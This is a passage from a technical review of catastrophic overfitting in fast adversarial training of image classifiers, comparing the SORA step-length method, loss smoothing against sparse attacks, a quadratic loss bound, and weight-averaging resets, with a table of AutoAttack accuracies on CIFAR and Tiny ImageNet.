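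Their method, SORA, estimates the best step length from a quadratic approximation of the loss. Let $p = \operatorname{sign}(g)$, and let $g'$ be the gradient at the attacked point. The step for the next batch has a maximum length of

$$\alpha^* = \min\left(2\varepsilon,\; \frac{0.02}{1 - p^\top g'/\|g\|_1}\right),$$

with the ratio $p^\top g'/\|g\|_1$ averaged over recent batches, and $2\varepsilon$ used whenever the ratio is 1 or more. Each coordinate then moves by a random amount between 0 and $\alpha^*$. If the loss is linear along the step, $g' = g$ and the ratio is 1. The parameter update already computes almost everything needed for $g'$, so the estimate is nearly free.

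At a budget of 8/255, the limit of $2\varepsilon$ applies unless the ratio falls below about 0.68. On CIFAR-10 the limit almost always applied, so the adaptive part of the method had an effect only in a few early batches. On PathMNIST, removing the adaptive part reduced accuracy against PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. Removing the random lengths instead left accuracy at 45.4%, which is evidence against the idea that variety in the step length prevents the collapse on that dataset.

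Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, found a collapse that a fixed step length cannot explain. Their attacker can change only a few pixels, but by any amount. A PreAct ResNet-18 trained on one-step sparse attacks had 0.0% accuracy against the strongest sparse attack on 20 pixels, compared with 36.2% after training on 20-step attacks. On the line between the clean images and the one-step perturbations, however, accuracy fell only from 77.5% to 69.1% before rising to 90.4%. The damaging perturbations were not on that line because they changed different pixels.

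Random starts did not help against this collapse, and GradAlign and remedies that adjust the step length were ineffective or insufficient. The collapse also followed a different course, with clean accuracy fluctuating throughout training. Zhong and colleagues attributed the instability to how abruptly the worst-case loss changes with the network's *parameters*. They proved that a bound on this effect grows with the distance between the worst perturbations before and after an update, which can be large when perturbations are sparse. They eliminated the collapse by smoothing the loss with soft labels (targets that spread some probability over the wrong classes) and a term that trades clean accuracy against robustness.

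Linearity could still matter despite this result, because if the loss were exactly linear, one gradient would identify the best pixels to change. But the loss would have to be linear over a much larger region than FGSM requires. Changing 20 pixels from black to white is a step of Euclidean length 7.7, compared with 1.7 for an FGSM step at 8/255. A penalty on random points in a small box does not enforce linearity over that larger region.

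### Accounts that blame the logits or the weights

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, left the attack alone and replaced the training loss with an upper bound. Let $u = f(x+\delta) - f(x)$ be the change in the logits under attack, $L$ the cross-entropy as a function of the logits, and $\nabla L$ its gradient at the clean logits. Then

$$L(f(x+\delta)) \;\le\; L(f(x)) + u^\top \nabla L + \tfrac14\|u\|_2^2 .$$

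The constant comes from the curvature of the cross-entropy, whose second derivative along $u$ is the variance of the entries of $u$ under the predicted probabilities. This variance is at most a quarter of the squared range of the entries, and the squared range is at most $2\|u\|_2^2$, so the second derivative is at most $\tfrac12\|u\|_2^2$. The second-order remainder in Taylor's theorem has a factor of $\tfrac12$, so it is at most $\tfrac14\|u\|_2^2$.

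Training on the bound penalises any large change in the logits, including changes that barely affect the cross-entropy because the network is already confident. You and Lee reported that this training made existing fast methods significantly more robust and their loss surfaces smoother. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that only the part of their penalty that limits the change in the logits prevented the collapse.

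However, the bound applies only to the perturbation that the attack finds. In the masked network example, the logit gap is the same at the FGSM point as at the image. If neither logit has changed, $u = 0$ and the bound equals the clean loss of 0.05. A masked solution can therefore minimise the bound as well as a robust one can. You and Lee offer a better loss more than an explanation of the collapse, and they predict that limiting the response of the logits helps no matter which one-step attack training uses.

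Pan instead compared two sets of weights from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255: the current weights and their exponential moving average, a running average that favours recent updates. In the 100 batches around the collapse, the current network's accuracy against 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged network's accuracy against PGD stayed between 44% and 46%.

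He then evaluated the model at points along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the attack at each point. After the collapse, robustness fell by 69% to 77% along this line, but the training loss never changed by more than 7.5%. He concluded that the weights drift in directions that hardly affect the training loss, so training does not correct the drift.

The distinctive prediction is that averaged weights stay robust when the current weights collapse, and that returning to the average restores robustness without any change to the attack or the loss. His method tests this by resetting the weights to their average when accuracy against PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. In CIFAR-10 runs with a training loss that couples clean and attacked logits, all four with the reset stayed robust, whereas two of four without it collapsed.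 With one of the seeds, a reset at a fixed epoch worked almost as well, which suggests that the benefit comes from the reset itself and not from detecting the drop.

The drift account conflicts less with the linearity account than it seems to. The one-step objective has a masked minimum and a robust one, and because both have a low loss, a nearly flat path between them in the training loss is unsurprising. The gradual loss of alignment that Pan measured occurs in the same runs. The drift account also has not led to a fix for plain FGSM training, where Pan diagnosed the drift. The average eventually follows the weights there, and the reset reached only 38.3% against AutoAttack, about the same as the average alone. Pan acknowledges that the theory requires a drift without a persistent direction, a condition that plain FGSM training does not meet. He also notes that four runs without a collapse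 are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%.

### The most recent accuracies

The next table gives the accuracy Pan reports against AutoAttack at 8/255, using ResNet-18 on the two CIFAR datasets and PreAct ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet. LIET, the strongest fast method published before Pan's, removes label information from the start of the attack. Pan took all the figures except those for his own method from the benchmark.

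| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |
| Pan's method | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% |
| ELLE | 32.5% | 21.2% | 18.8% |

The ELLE figure for CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of 25 points, so some runs must have collapsed. *SORA* reports 43.8% on CIFAR-10 with PreAct ResNet-18 and 45.0% with WideResNet-28, against the same attack and budget. These figures are not comparable with the benchmark's, because the benchmark trains for 100 epochs with label smoothing and *SORA* trains for about 30. Averaging the weights adds six points to PGD training on CIFAR-10, which is more than the gap between GradAlign and the best fast method. Pan's method takes 1.05 hours to train, compared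 with about two hours for PGD and 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest fast methods with two passes.

### Fully connected networks

The experiments in *SORA* cover residual networks and a vision transformer, and Pan's cover two residual networks. Zhong and colleagues also drew their conclusions from residual networks, as did Mehouachi and Jabari. The closest evidence about fully connected networks is still the MNIST experiment of Tramèr and colleagues, in which single-step training weakened FGSM less on a fully connected network than on most convolutional ones.

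The three-pixel filter suggests a possible reason. A fully connected network can represent the same unit, but without shared weights it would have to learn a separate copy for every position in the image. That is about a thousand copies for a 32 × 32 image, compared with one in a convolutional network. It may therefore be much harder for a fully connected network to collapse within a hundred or so updates. This conjecture is untested in these accounts, but testing it would require only a small network and the alignment measure.
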